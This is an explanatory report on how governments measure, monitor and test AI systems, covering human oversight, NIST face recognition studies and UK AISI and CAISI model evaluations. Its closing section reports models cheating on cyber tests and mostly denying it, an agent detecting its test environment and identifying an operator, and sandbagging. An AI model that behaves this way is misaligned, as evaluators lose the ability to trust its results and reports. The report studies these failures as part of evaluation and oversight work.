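# How governments measure and monitor AI systems, and how people and machines can work together safely

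## What governments do not know about AI systems, and what a human-machine team is

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work which normally takes human intelligence, such as writing text, recognising faces or judging whether an application meets a set of rules. Governments regulate the companies that build and sell these systems, and also use the systems in their own offices, courts and armed forces. In both roles, they need to know what a system does in practice, which requires measurement, and they usually rely on people to work alongside the system and catch its mistakes. Research on human-machine teams, much of it military, studies how people and automated systems work together.

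### Measurement and monitoring

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), an early proposal for public measurement of AI, defines measurement as gathering information that reduces expected uncertainty about something. Measurement in this sense has to start from a stated question, because without one there is no uncertainty to reduce. It does not have to produce an exact figure. If an official believes that between a tenth and a half of hospitals use AI to read scans, and a small survey narrows that range to between a fifth and a third, the survey counts as a measurement. A survey that turns up a surprise and leaves the official less sure than before also counts, because the definition only requires that information of that kind reduce uncertainty on average.

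Monitoring means repeating the same measurement over time to detect changes. Governments already monitor inflation and traffic on major roads. Some questions about AI need only one good measurement, such as whether a product complies with a rule today. Others need a series of measurements, such as how fast a use of AI is spreading.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (then called CAISI), uses "monitoring" for any measurement of a system after release, whether or not anyone repeats it. A narrower sense, which covers only repeated measurement, is more useful for policy because a single check after release cannot reveal drift, a change in a system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy once people have started using it.

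### Developers, deployers and agents

A model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question or a scanned form, into an output. A system is one or more models together with the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window or a link to an office's records. The developer is the organisation that builds the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, either internally or in a product or service for the public. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, draws this distinction in definitions based partly on American and Australian government standards.

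Other companies often stand between developer and deployer. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) identify the model host, which runs the model on its computers and lets customers send requests to it, and the application developer, which builds the product people use. For example, Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, a model developed by the French company Mistral, and the language-learning company Duolingo built an application on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. A single company can also fill every role. OpenAI develops and hosts the models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, and runs the application.

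An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with limited human input. If a user asks about flights to Lisbon, an ordinary chatbot replies with text, whereas an agent may open the airline's website and buy a ticket. It can be hard to tell who is responsible for an agent, because the company selling it may leave much of its design to the customer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, gives the example of HubSpot, a business software company, which lets customers configure its Breeze agents. HubSpot may then see only part of what the agents do.

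Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of a model or system before its release, and post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of it in real use. Governments need both because tests happen in controlled conditions, the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, and real users do things that no tester thought of. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with expert advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well as the unadjusted models on standard tests, so the test scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

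### Who holds which information

The facts a government would want about an AI system mostly exist somewhere, scattered among companies that each hold a part.

The developer knows the most about the model itself, including its training data, the safety problems that came up during development and its results on internal tests. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers keep much of this information private, and the leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. The developer knows less about how the model is used. It can see incoming requests when it runs its own service, but if another company has built a product on the model, the developer may not know what the product is for unless that company tells it.

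A company that serves a model to customers receives and processes their requests, although those customers often expect it not to read them. A cloud provider that only rents out computers sees less. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of what such providers could do for regulators, finds that they keep good records of their customers' identities and computing use. They could probably also tell whether a large customer is training a model or running one for many users, but they cannot check the details of a customer's code or data without looking at it directly. A cloud provider's records might therefore show that a ministry runs a language model heavily on weekdays, but not whether the model drafts letters or ranks asylum applications.

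The deployer is best placed to see an AI system's consequences. A hospital can check whether patients the system marked as low-risk came back a week later, and an employer can look at whom it hired. But the deployer typically knows little about how the developer trained the model, and may not know about all of its own AI use. In workshops reported by Rao and colleagues, participants complained that employees put work questions to AI services through personal accounts, where the organisation could not see them.

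Even this scattered information may be missing for models whose developers publish the weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does). Anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model and run it privately. No large host then holds the records, and Stein and colleagues expect data on how the model is used to be hard to collect at scale.

AI companies have legitimate reasons for some of their secrecy. Logs of what people type into an AI system can contain medical or financial details that a company may not lawfully share without consent, and contracts with business customers often promise confidentiality. Companies also have a commercial motive, since figures on which industries are adopting a product would be useful to competitors. A government that makes no special effort to find out more will see roughly what a journalist sees: published documents, news of things that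 went wrong, and the products on sale.

A government can improve on this in three ways. First, it can test systems itself. Whittlestone and Clark had in mind testing products on the open market, with no more access than an ordinary customer gets. This needs nobody's permission, but it shows how a product behaves under test and very little about who uses it or for what. Second, a government can ask companies for information. By 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes had voluntary agreements with leading developers to test models before release, and Stein and colleagues suggest extending such agreements to information about use. Asking is quick and flexible, but it depends on goodwill, so the companies that answer most fully may not be typical of the rest. Third, a government can compel companies to provide information. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the national statistics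 office require businesses to answer its surveys, and the European Union's AI Act has provisions on monitoring after release and on reporting serious incidents. Compulsion reaches companies that would not volunteer information, but officials have to know which data would answer their question.

### Human-machine teams and human oversight

A human-machine team is a group of people and automated systems that depend on each other to carry out a shared task. It is also called a human-AI team when the automated part is an AI system. The idea comes from research on human teams. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, describes a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and responsibilities and pursue a particular goal. The committee thinks an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on a role and works interdependently with the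 other members, even if it does not resemble a person. The committee considers a person working with a trained animal a better comparison than two colleagues, because the animal has different abilities from its handler and specialises in a few tasks.

It is harder to say where a tool ends and a team member begins. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human machine teaming* discusses this difficulty alongside MAGIC CARPET, a US Navy system that helps pilots land on aircraft carriers. Such a landing ordinarily takes hundreds of small corrections. With the system on, the pilot holds the flight path and the computer makes most of the adjustments, leaving fewer than ten to the pilot. The system could be called a very good tool, or the pilot and system a small team. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a broad US military idea of human-machine teaming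 that includes robots, virtual assistants and decision-support software with no visible presence. It also judged that the systems of the day were still largely tools. For a government trying to work out whether an arrangement is safe, the label probably matters less than how far the result depends on both the person and the machine. If it depends on both, examining either alone will not show how good the result is.

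The National Academies committee states that having an AI system as a team member does not imply a loss of human control, and that how the team is controlled is a separate matter that depends on the task.

Human oversight is a person's duty and ability to understand, check, correct or stop a system. An employer can create the duty in a job description, but the ability depends on conditions such as enough time to look at the case, information that does not come from the system itself, and the standing to disagree with it. In one common form of oversight, the "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves each action before the system carries it out. In another, the person sets the system's task, watches it run and steps in when something looks wrong. This takes less of the supervisor's time, but it works only if the supervisor notices the problem soon enough to act.

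### Why measurement and supervision belong together

Governments often permit a risky use of AI on the condition that a person supervises it. Konaev and colleagues report that the US military pairs people with machines partly to limit the risks of machines acting unchecked. Similarly, a civilian office may let software recommend that the state refuse somebody money, provided an official makes the decision. Such conditions work only if the person catches the errors that matter. If the official approves whatever appears on the screen, the machine is in effect acting unchecked, even though the rule has been followed. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, a tendency that researchers call automation bias.

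A government that relies on human supervision of AI systems needs to measure whether that supervision works. Tests of a model before release cannot show this, because they leave out the official who will use it, along with that official's workload and manager. The government has to measure supervision where the model is used, and outsiders can see little of what happens there.

The interaction between people and AI systems may have received too little attention. Rao and colleagues drew on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten US federal agencies. This interaction made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the material from the papers, which they treat as a possible sign that research lags behind practitioners' concerns. A count of remarks by people who chose to attend is weak evidence for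 that, but the participants' specific complaints are plausible. One was that organisations understand little about how users change their behaviour after working with a system for a while. For example, a supervisor who checked every case carefully in the first month may no longer do so in the twelfth.

### An invented example: the benefits office

A hypothetical public benefits office handles 10,000 claims a month. For each claim, an AI system reads the form and supporting documents and recommends approval or refusal. A caseworker then confirms or overrides the recommendation. The rules allow the office to use the system because no decision goes out without this step.

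The office is the deployer. It bought the application from a software company. The application runs on rented cloud computers and relies on a model from a separate developer. The system only recommends, so it is not an agent. The system and the caseworkers form a human-machine team, because the system cannot issue a decision and the caseworkers could not get through the month's files as quickly without it.

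Now suppose the minister responsible wants to know whether the arrangement is working. The answers lie in different places.

| Question | Who could answer it |
|---|---|
| How did the underlying model perform in tests before release? | The developer |
| How heavily does the office use the system? | The cloud provider, roughly; the office, exactly |
| How often do caseworkers override a recommendation? | The office, if its software keeps both the recommendation and the final decision |
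| How long does a caseworker spend on a file before confirming? | The office or the software company, if either of them logs it |
| Was a given decision correct? | Nobody, until someone examines the claim again |

Most months the minister would learn only that a caseworker decided all 10,000 claims. That would be true whether staff read every file and disagreed with the system when they should, or just pressed "confirm". Complaints from the public could reveal wrongful refusals, but people whose claims were wrongly approved would have good reason to stay quiet.

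## The case for public measurement of AI

In August 2021, Whittlestone and Clark published a proposal for governments to measure AI permanently and systematically. At the time, Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge University research centre and Clark at Anthropic, an AI company he had co-founded. Later British proposals built on their reasoning.

### The argument

Companies put face recognition, tools for faking video and powerful recommendation systems on the market before governments understood what these could do, and officials then struggled to catch up. Whittlestone and Clark blame much of this lag on poor information, because governments typically learned about AI by calling experts together, which is slow and irregular. They concede that an expert panel can be the best option where little is known, but argue that a government without continuous monitoring will often fail to notice that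 it needs one.

Much of the missing information already exists. AI researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test items with known answers, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. Researchers also post many of their papers online for free, so anyone can track which topics are growing. The systems that troubled governments in 2021 had been in development for well over a decade. A ministry that had followed the scores and papers in image recognition could have paid much earlier for research on bias or for more diverse collections of photographs.

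They conclude from this that continuous public measurement would let governments act earlier and use milder measures than regulation. A ministry that spots a problem early can publish a ranking of products, fund research or run a competition. This conclusion is the weakest step in their argument, because knowing about a problem early does not make anyone act on it. They anticipate part of this difficulty, warning that a government might set up a measurement body whose findings never reach decision-makers, and they recommend starting with small projects that answer a question a department has already asked.

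### What to measure, and for what purpose

The proposal covers two classes of things: systems already in use, and the development of new capabilities.

The paper's main example for systems in use is Gender Shades, a 2018 academic audit which found that commercial face-analysis products performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its product in response, and the US standards agency NIST followed with much larger tests. But both projects measured products at a single point in time, and companies keep changing their products. Whittlestone and Clark want governments to run such tests continuously. Where no good test exists, a government could create one, for instance by collecting recordings of regional accents to check whether speech recognition works equally well for everyone.

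Governments would track new capabilities through research papers, benchmark scores, and inputs such as data, money and computing power. Combining measures can reveal more than any single measure. For example, researchers have built harder versions of the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, one with unaltered photographs that confuse AI systems and another with cartoons and sculptures of familiar objects. If scores on the original rise much faster than scores on the harder versions, AI systems are getting better at the original test without becoming equally dependable on other kinds of images.

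The proposal lists six uses for the results:

- checking whether products comply with regulation, and still comply after an update
- ranking products publicly, so that buyers can compare them and companies compete to improve
- setting common methods for assessing a system's impact
- comparing countries' strengths in AI
- deciding which research to fund
- giving early warning of risks and opportunities

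For example, a field with fast progress and few papers may deserve more funding, while one with many papers and little progress may be stuck on a problem that needs targeted support.

The suggested pilot projects each start from a policy question.

| Policy question | Pilot project |
|---|---|
| Where do harmful biases come from? | Survey whom existing datasets represent, then fund new data to fill the gaps |
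| How competitive is the country? | Compare its publications and technical results with those of others |
| How fast is a sensitive field moving? | Host competitions, such as finding weaknesses in widely used vision systems |
| How can government speed up useful products? | Fund better assessment methods in commercially important areas |
| How might AI change jobs? | Track AI systems deployed for economically important tasks |
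| What harm is AI causing? | Record concrete cases nationally |
| Which sectors are adopting AI? | Count the systems in use, sector by sector |
| Whom might a government need to regulate? | Track who controls talent, data and computing power |

Whittlestone and Clark expect governments to contract out some of this work, especially where it needs deep technical skill. A ministry might define what it wants to know about image generators and pay a university to read the papers. But they want government to set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure (the combined datasets, search tools and indexes) in-house. In-house work is more likely to fit what policymakers need. It also trains public servants who can advise other departments and leaves the state with tools it can reuse without depending on a supplier.

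They predict that if governments do not act, some version of three things will happen "over the coming years". Companies will exploit the lack of measurement to release AI that harms third parties, and governments will have no tools to deal with it. The information gap between governments and companies will widen, so new products will surprise policymakers and lead to hurried, badly informed laws. Others will do the measuring instead, most likely through privately funded schemes that serve commercial interests.

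### How much governments would see

The 2021 proposal would give officials only the access an ordinary customer has. This avoids disputes over trade secrets, but it prevents officials from examining systems that a company has not released. However, the proposal allows that companies might privately share confidential information about emerging security threats.

Whether customer access is enough depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as the auditor. They varied the auditor's size, how much of the audited model it could see and how many queries it could make. Extra queries and computing power helped more than seeing inside the model when the task was to estimate the gap between the model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access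 to the model's inner layers was decisive when the task was to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one. The experiments on these two tasks used small models built for the purpose, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a commercial system. They suggest that customer access suits the bias tests the 2021 proposal had in mind, as long as the company is not cheating.

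Earlier work on auditing is consistent with this view. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, in which the auditor sees only a system's outputs, as the minimum, partly because auditors can then use the same procedure on systems with different designs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that rigorous audits need deeper access, which is compatible with treating black-box access as the minimum.

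Later proposals asked for information that customers don't see. In June 2023 Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, suggested that leading developers voluntarily send the British government reports on their largest new models. The reports would cover test results and computing power, and ideally the first would arrive at least a month before training began. Testing a finished model could not replace these reports, because officials would already have lost the time to prepare.

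American proposals from 2026 would require some disclosure from AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would enforce one Senate measure on disclosure (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A House bill would cover training data, computing power and a model's safeguards on sensitive subjects (FedScoop, *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

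### What the Ada Lovelace Institute and Clark added

The fullest British development of the idea is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), which an independent research institute wrote with support from a government research programme. It adopts the 2021 definitions and sorts what a government could measure into five kinds. The invented benefits office from the previous section can illustrate them:

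- inputs, such as the computing power the system uses
- facts about the model and its data, such as who developed it and how large it is
- processes, such as the tests the supplier ran before selling it
- outputs and outcomes, such as the number of claims it handles and its documented errors
- side effects, such as caseworkers losing the skill to judge a claim themselves

The paper also explains why existing private trackers cannot replace government measurement. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relies on news stories and user reports, so it probably over-represents dramatic failures and misses small, common ones. The research group Epoch keeps a database of large models but depends on what developers publish, so it misses unreleased ones. Some trackers depend on small organisations that may stop running them. A government can require companies to report in a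 standard form and can receive commercial secrets they would never publish.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants central government to leave some of the data collection to sector regulators. Medical and care regulators, for example, already know the makers of diagnostic devices and how hospitals use them, so they can interpret information about AI diagnosis better than central government can. This arrangement works less well for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. If every regulator questioned the same developer separately, the requests would overlap and might conflict. The institute therefore suggests a central body to deal with these developers directly and look for faults that recur across sectors.

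It also proposed three pilots to start immediately: a national record of AI harms, regular figures on the use of computing power, and advance notice when a company plans to train a very large model. The last two depend on a link between computing power and capability, which the institute warns could weaken as training becomes more efficient.

In the handbook chapter *Information Markets and AI Development*, Clark (2023) returns to the claim that the field already produces usable measures. He describes how AI researchers use metrics to regulate themselves informally, and argues that governments could build the same data into policymaking, beginning with infrastructure to monitor AI publications. He also says that benchmarks are becoming irrelevant at an increasing rate. A government would therefore have to keep updating its measures.

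### Objections and replies

Public measurement can be expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, typically takes at least six months to develop even in rich countries. In one study, almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources their sandboxes would need. The usual reply is to start small. Mulani and Whittlestone thought a policy manager and two experts could run their scheme, and counting published papers is cheap. Starting small answers the objection for a small reporting office, but much less well for continuous testing of products across an economy. The institute accepts that regulators could audit only a fraction of systems, and would focus audits on the riskiest and least understood.

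**Surveillance and privacy.** A government that tests face recognition needs images of faces, and one that studies AI use may want to see what people type into AI systems. Whittlestone and Clark reply that governments should test products on existing datasets and not gather new ones that might infringe privacy. This protects the people in the data less than it seems to, because some existing datasets may have privacy problems too. Goyal and colleagues also note that people can extract training data from a model through ordinary customer access.

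Governments also use AI and have interests of their own. Under the 2021 proposal, a government would follow research on recognising pedestrians from one camera to the next, and an agency could use that knowledge to buy such a system as easily as to regulate one. According to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*, the US defence department sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on safeguards against mass surveillance. The rules on testing data do not address this concern, so the law should also limit what agencies may do with the results.

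**Capture by industry.** Companies may shape the measures that officials use to judge them. The 2021 proposal gives this as a reason for public measurement, arguing that if governments stay out, companies will set the standards and "mark their own work". *From Principles to Rules* (2024) adds that regulators collecting information are less open to industry influence than standards bodies. But officials still need people who understand the systems. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that most researchers able to evaluate the leading models work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

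Money raises the same problem. In October 2026, Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reported that AI companies might pay the salaries of the evaluators who judge their models under a bill Anthropic had proposed to Congress. Clark's position at Anthropic is a reason to look closely at who would choose the measures, though it does not refute his argument. Keeping objectives and data inside government gives some protection, provided the government can hire people who can challenge what a company tells them.

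**Premature metrics.** A bad official measure may be worse than none if policymakers trust it. Clark himself made much of this case in Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), an interview with three creators of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field. He compared AI to a car industry that has no shared unit like horsepower, so each maker invents its own. He also warned against single scores, since a face recognition system can do reasonably well overall and very badly for one group. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that a system may score well because the test items were in its training data.

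Whittlestone and Clark answer that governments should help build better measures, and they accept that measures alone cannot capture AI's effects on society. This is reasonable for research and pilot projects, but less so once a law depends on the score, because changing the measure then changes who is breaking the law.

Governments that rely on companies or markets for information about AI may get less of it over time. Developers know their models best, and buyers and investors have reasons to demand facts, but companies can choose to publish less. In 2020 OpenAI released details of GPT-3's design, training and data, according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. In 2023 it withheld such details for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. By 2026 the AI Index reported that data transparency in the field was declining, according to IAPP's *A view from DC* (2026).

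Financial markets depend partly on the law for their information. Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* points out that American investors get much of theirs from reports that Congress made compulsory after the crash of 1929.

Mandatory reporting also has a weakness, because a company that must report every dangerous result may decide to run fewer tests. Mulani and Whittlestone saw this risk even in a voluntary scheme, and suggested assurances about how officials would use the reports, possibly including protection from liability. Such protection could encourage candour, but people later harmed by a model might then have a weaker claim against its developer.

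## Government testing of AI models

Governments can also test models themselves, so they depend less on what companies choose to report. They still need access to the model, a clear idea of the risk they are testing for, suitable tasks, enough runs and a sound way to score the results. NIST dealt with most of these problems when it tested face recognition, years before governments began testing chatbots.

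### NIST's 2019 face recognition study

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested whether face recognition worked equally well for people of different sexes, ages and races or countries of birth. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on photographs from the same government collections, which held 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The photographs were police mugshots and pictures from immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. The developers, mostly companies, gave NIST permission to publish the results.

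The algorithms had two tasks. In one-to-one matching, software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks. In one-to-many matching, it searches a database for a person. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of one person. A phone's owner can usually fix a false negative by trying again, but a false positive in a police search can lead to a false accusation.

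Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the operator sets a threshold above which a pair counts as a match. Nearly all real systems use one threshold for everyone, so Grother and colleagues compared error rates between groups at a fixed threshold. Most academic studies had held the false positive rate constant instead, which hid differences in that rate.

Those differences were the main finding. False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. At a factor of 100, an algorithm that wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 in one group wrongly matches one in 1,000 in another. On the immigration photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed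 in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters, but the study did not investigate causes.

Some one-to-many algorithms showed no detectable differences in false positives between demographic groups, and NIST noted in its summary that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. Grother and colleagues therefore chose not to average results across algorithms, and advised system owners to use their own photographs to test the algorithm they use.

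NIST's study did not include surveillance video or pictures from the internet. It also did not measure the accuracy of the people who use the software. In some investigations, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, and a person looks for a match among them. The software's false positive rate is then irrelevant, and the result depends on the reviewer.

### From access to report

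A government can test a model with published weights without the developer's permission. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, by running its own copy on cloud computers. For other models, governments need the developer's cooperation. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, works voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI, and also lists partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Developers who cooperate can give testers access that customers don't get. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Such tests measure what a model is capable of, which may be far more than the public can get it to do.

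The agency then chooses what to test for. NIST (2026) lists tracking the competition between the United States and China among CAISI's focus areas, so the DeepSeek evaluation measured how far the model was behind American ones. UK AISI's cyber tests measure how much of an attack a model can carry out without human help. A model several months behind the leaders could do badly in CAISI's comparison and still worry UK AISI, because it may be capable of causing harm.

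A buyer such as a hospital may need to ask a different question. In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for organisations that want to build tests around their own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with one-size-fits-all testing.

CAISI tested DeepSeek on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the overall set in advance, so it could not pick the tests that made DeepSeek look weak. UK AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

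Testers also have to set the conditions of each run. They usually limit the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI allowed up to a million weighted tokens per task on two of its benchmarks, while UK AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt on its range. The scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, also affects the score. To check that it had set up DeepSeek's model correctly, CAISI first reproduced the company's published score on one science benchmark.

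To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, with similar margins. For a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, these scores imply success rates of about 75% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

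CAISI's report put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had put it level with models only two months old. Some of CAISI's scores show where the difference arose:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
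| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (reasoning, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

The gaps are much wider on the two unpublished benchmarks. DeepSeek's model may have seen some public test items in training, but the table does not prove it. The unpublished tests are also harder, which leaves more room for differences. The gap was also wide on CAISI's cybersecurity benchmark, which CAISI did not class as held out.

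### Why NIST sequesters its test data

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that evaluates AI models with unpublished tests. Organisations can submit a dataset and a task, and developers can submit a model. NIST runs the model on the data in a closed environment and publishes the score with a measure of its uncertainty.

NIST gives two reasons for keeping the data sequestered. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, so a good score is less likely to come from memory. NIST can also use data whose owners want to keep it private, and it hopes to eventually handle sensitive but unclassified government data. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to give submitted models the same protected status.

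Sequestering test data works best if the model is run where the data is held, because sending questions to a model on its developer's own servers in effect gives the developer the questions. Even in a closed environment, a developer that submits one version after another can learn from the scores which changes help on that particular test. Secrecy also makes errors in the answer key harder to find, because outside researchers cannot check it.

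NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a programme that began with three tests and results from one model. The first tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST wants to expand the programme to hundreds of tasks and datasets, but for now it warns in its guidance against expecting similar results on new tasks.

### What ten attempts can show

In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model later succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

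Ten attempts are too few to show that. A model makes different choices each time it runs, so the rate in ten attempts can be well away from the rate in a thousand. A confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For n attempts with a success rate of p, and with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

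For 3 successes in 10, this gives a range of about 11% to 60% (36% plus or minus 25 points). For 6 in 10, the range is about 31% to 83%.

Overlapping intervals do not show whether two rates differ, so it is better to compare the versions directly. Fisher's exact test does this by counting the possible ways to divide the nine successes in twenty attempts between the two versions. If the versions were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance about 37% of the time. These runs alone therefore do not establish an improvement.

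The newer version may well be better. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But UK AISI would need roughly 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in success rate from 30% to 60% on The Last Ones.

That would probably be affordable. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the median successful run on Zero Energy, a harder range that UK AISI used later in 2026, cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At those prices, 84 attempts would cost about $14,000 to $36,000, though failed runs could cost more.

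Small samples are less of a problem when the difference is large. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all 12 runs (a Wilson interval of about 76% to 100%), and GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, the chance that it would fail every time and GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed every time would be 1 in 455 if the two models were equally able.

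Testers can run a model more times on one cyber range, a simulated network, to measure how reliably it completes that range. They learn little about how it would perform on other networks unless they use a wider variety of tasks. UK AISI also has a suite of shorter cyber tasks, which it uses to estimate the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. Only six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so UK AISI could not use the suite to measure the model's limit.

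UK AISI has released a tool that keeps a test running where uncertainty is high and stops it once the estimate is precise or stable enough. NIST's document AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis. That would make it clearer whether a margin of error covers only the tasks in the test or also similar tasks outside it.

### What weakens a test result

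OpenAI disclosed that it had inadvertently mixed parts of several standard benchmarks into GPT-4's training data, a problem known as contamination. Testers can guard against this by withholding test items, as NIST does, and by replacing them regularly.

Withholding test items does not prevent faults in the test itself. In Zero Energy, a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. The result still shows what the models could do with that access, but not whether they could have gained it unaided. UK AISI plans to isolate the network better and to test starting points inside and outside it separately. A model's failure can also be misleading. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower after getting stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial controls.

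A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. The clues that reveal a test are difficult to remove. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was, despite initial countermeasures.

A model can also cheat by getting the score without doing the task as the tester intended. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models would not admit it when asked. Asking the model is therefore a poor check, so UK AISI examines the record of what the model did. It has released software that helps evaluators follow long runs and decide which parts to read closely. It has also compared ten methods of detecting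 sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test.

Making a test more secure can make it less realistic. UK AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it has since tightened that access, after an incident during testing.

Two agencies can test the same model competently and get different results because their set-ups differ. CAISI notes that its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffolds and token budgets. The budget matters a great deal. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on UK AISI's two earlier ranges and found that each tenfold increase in computing power brought a roughly similar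 gain in performance, with no sign of levelling off.

A low token budget can therefore make a model look safer than it is. UK AISI still caps its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models from different years, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. This seems a reasonable compromise if the agency also publishes results at higher budgets, as it does for its ranges.

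The choice of tests also affects estimates of how far a model trails the leading ones. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another model with published weights were 4 to 7 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, whereas CAISI's estimate of about eight months covered five fields. The two figures do not contradict each other, but a minister who saw only one might draw the wrong conclusion.

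The simulated networks also differ from real ones. The Last Ones had no human defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Claude Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation, and planned ranges with active defences.

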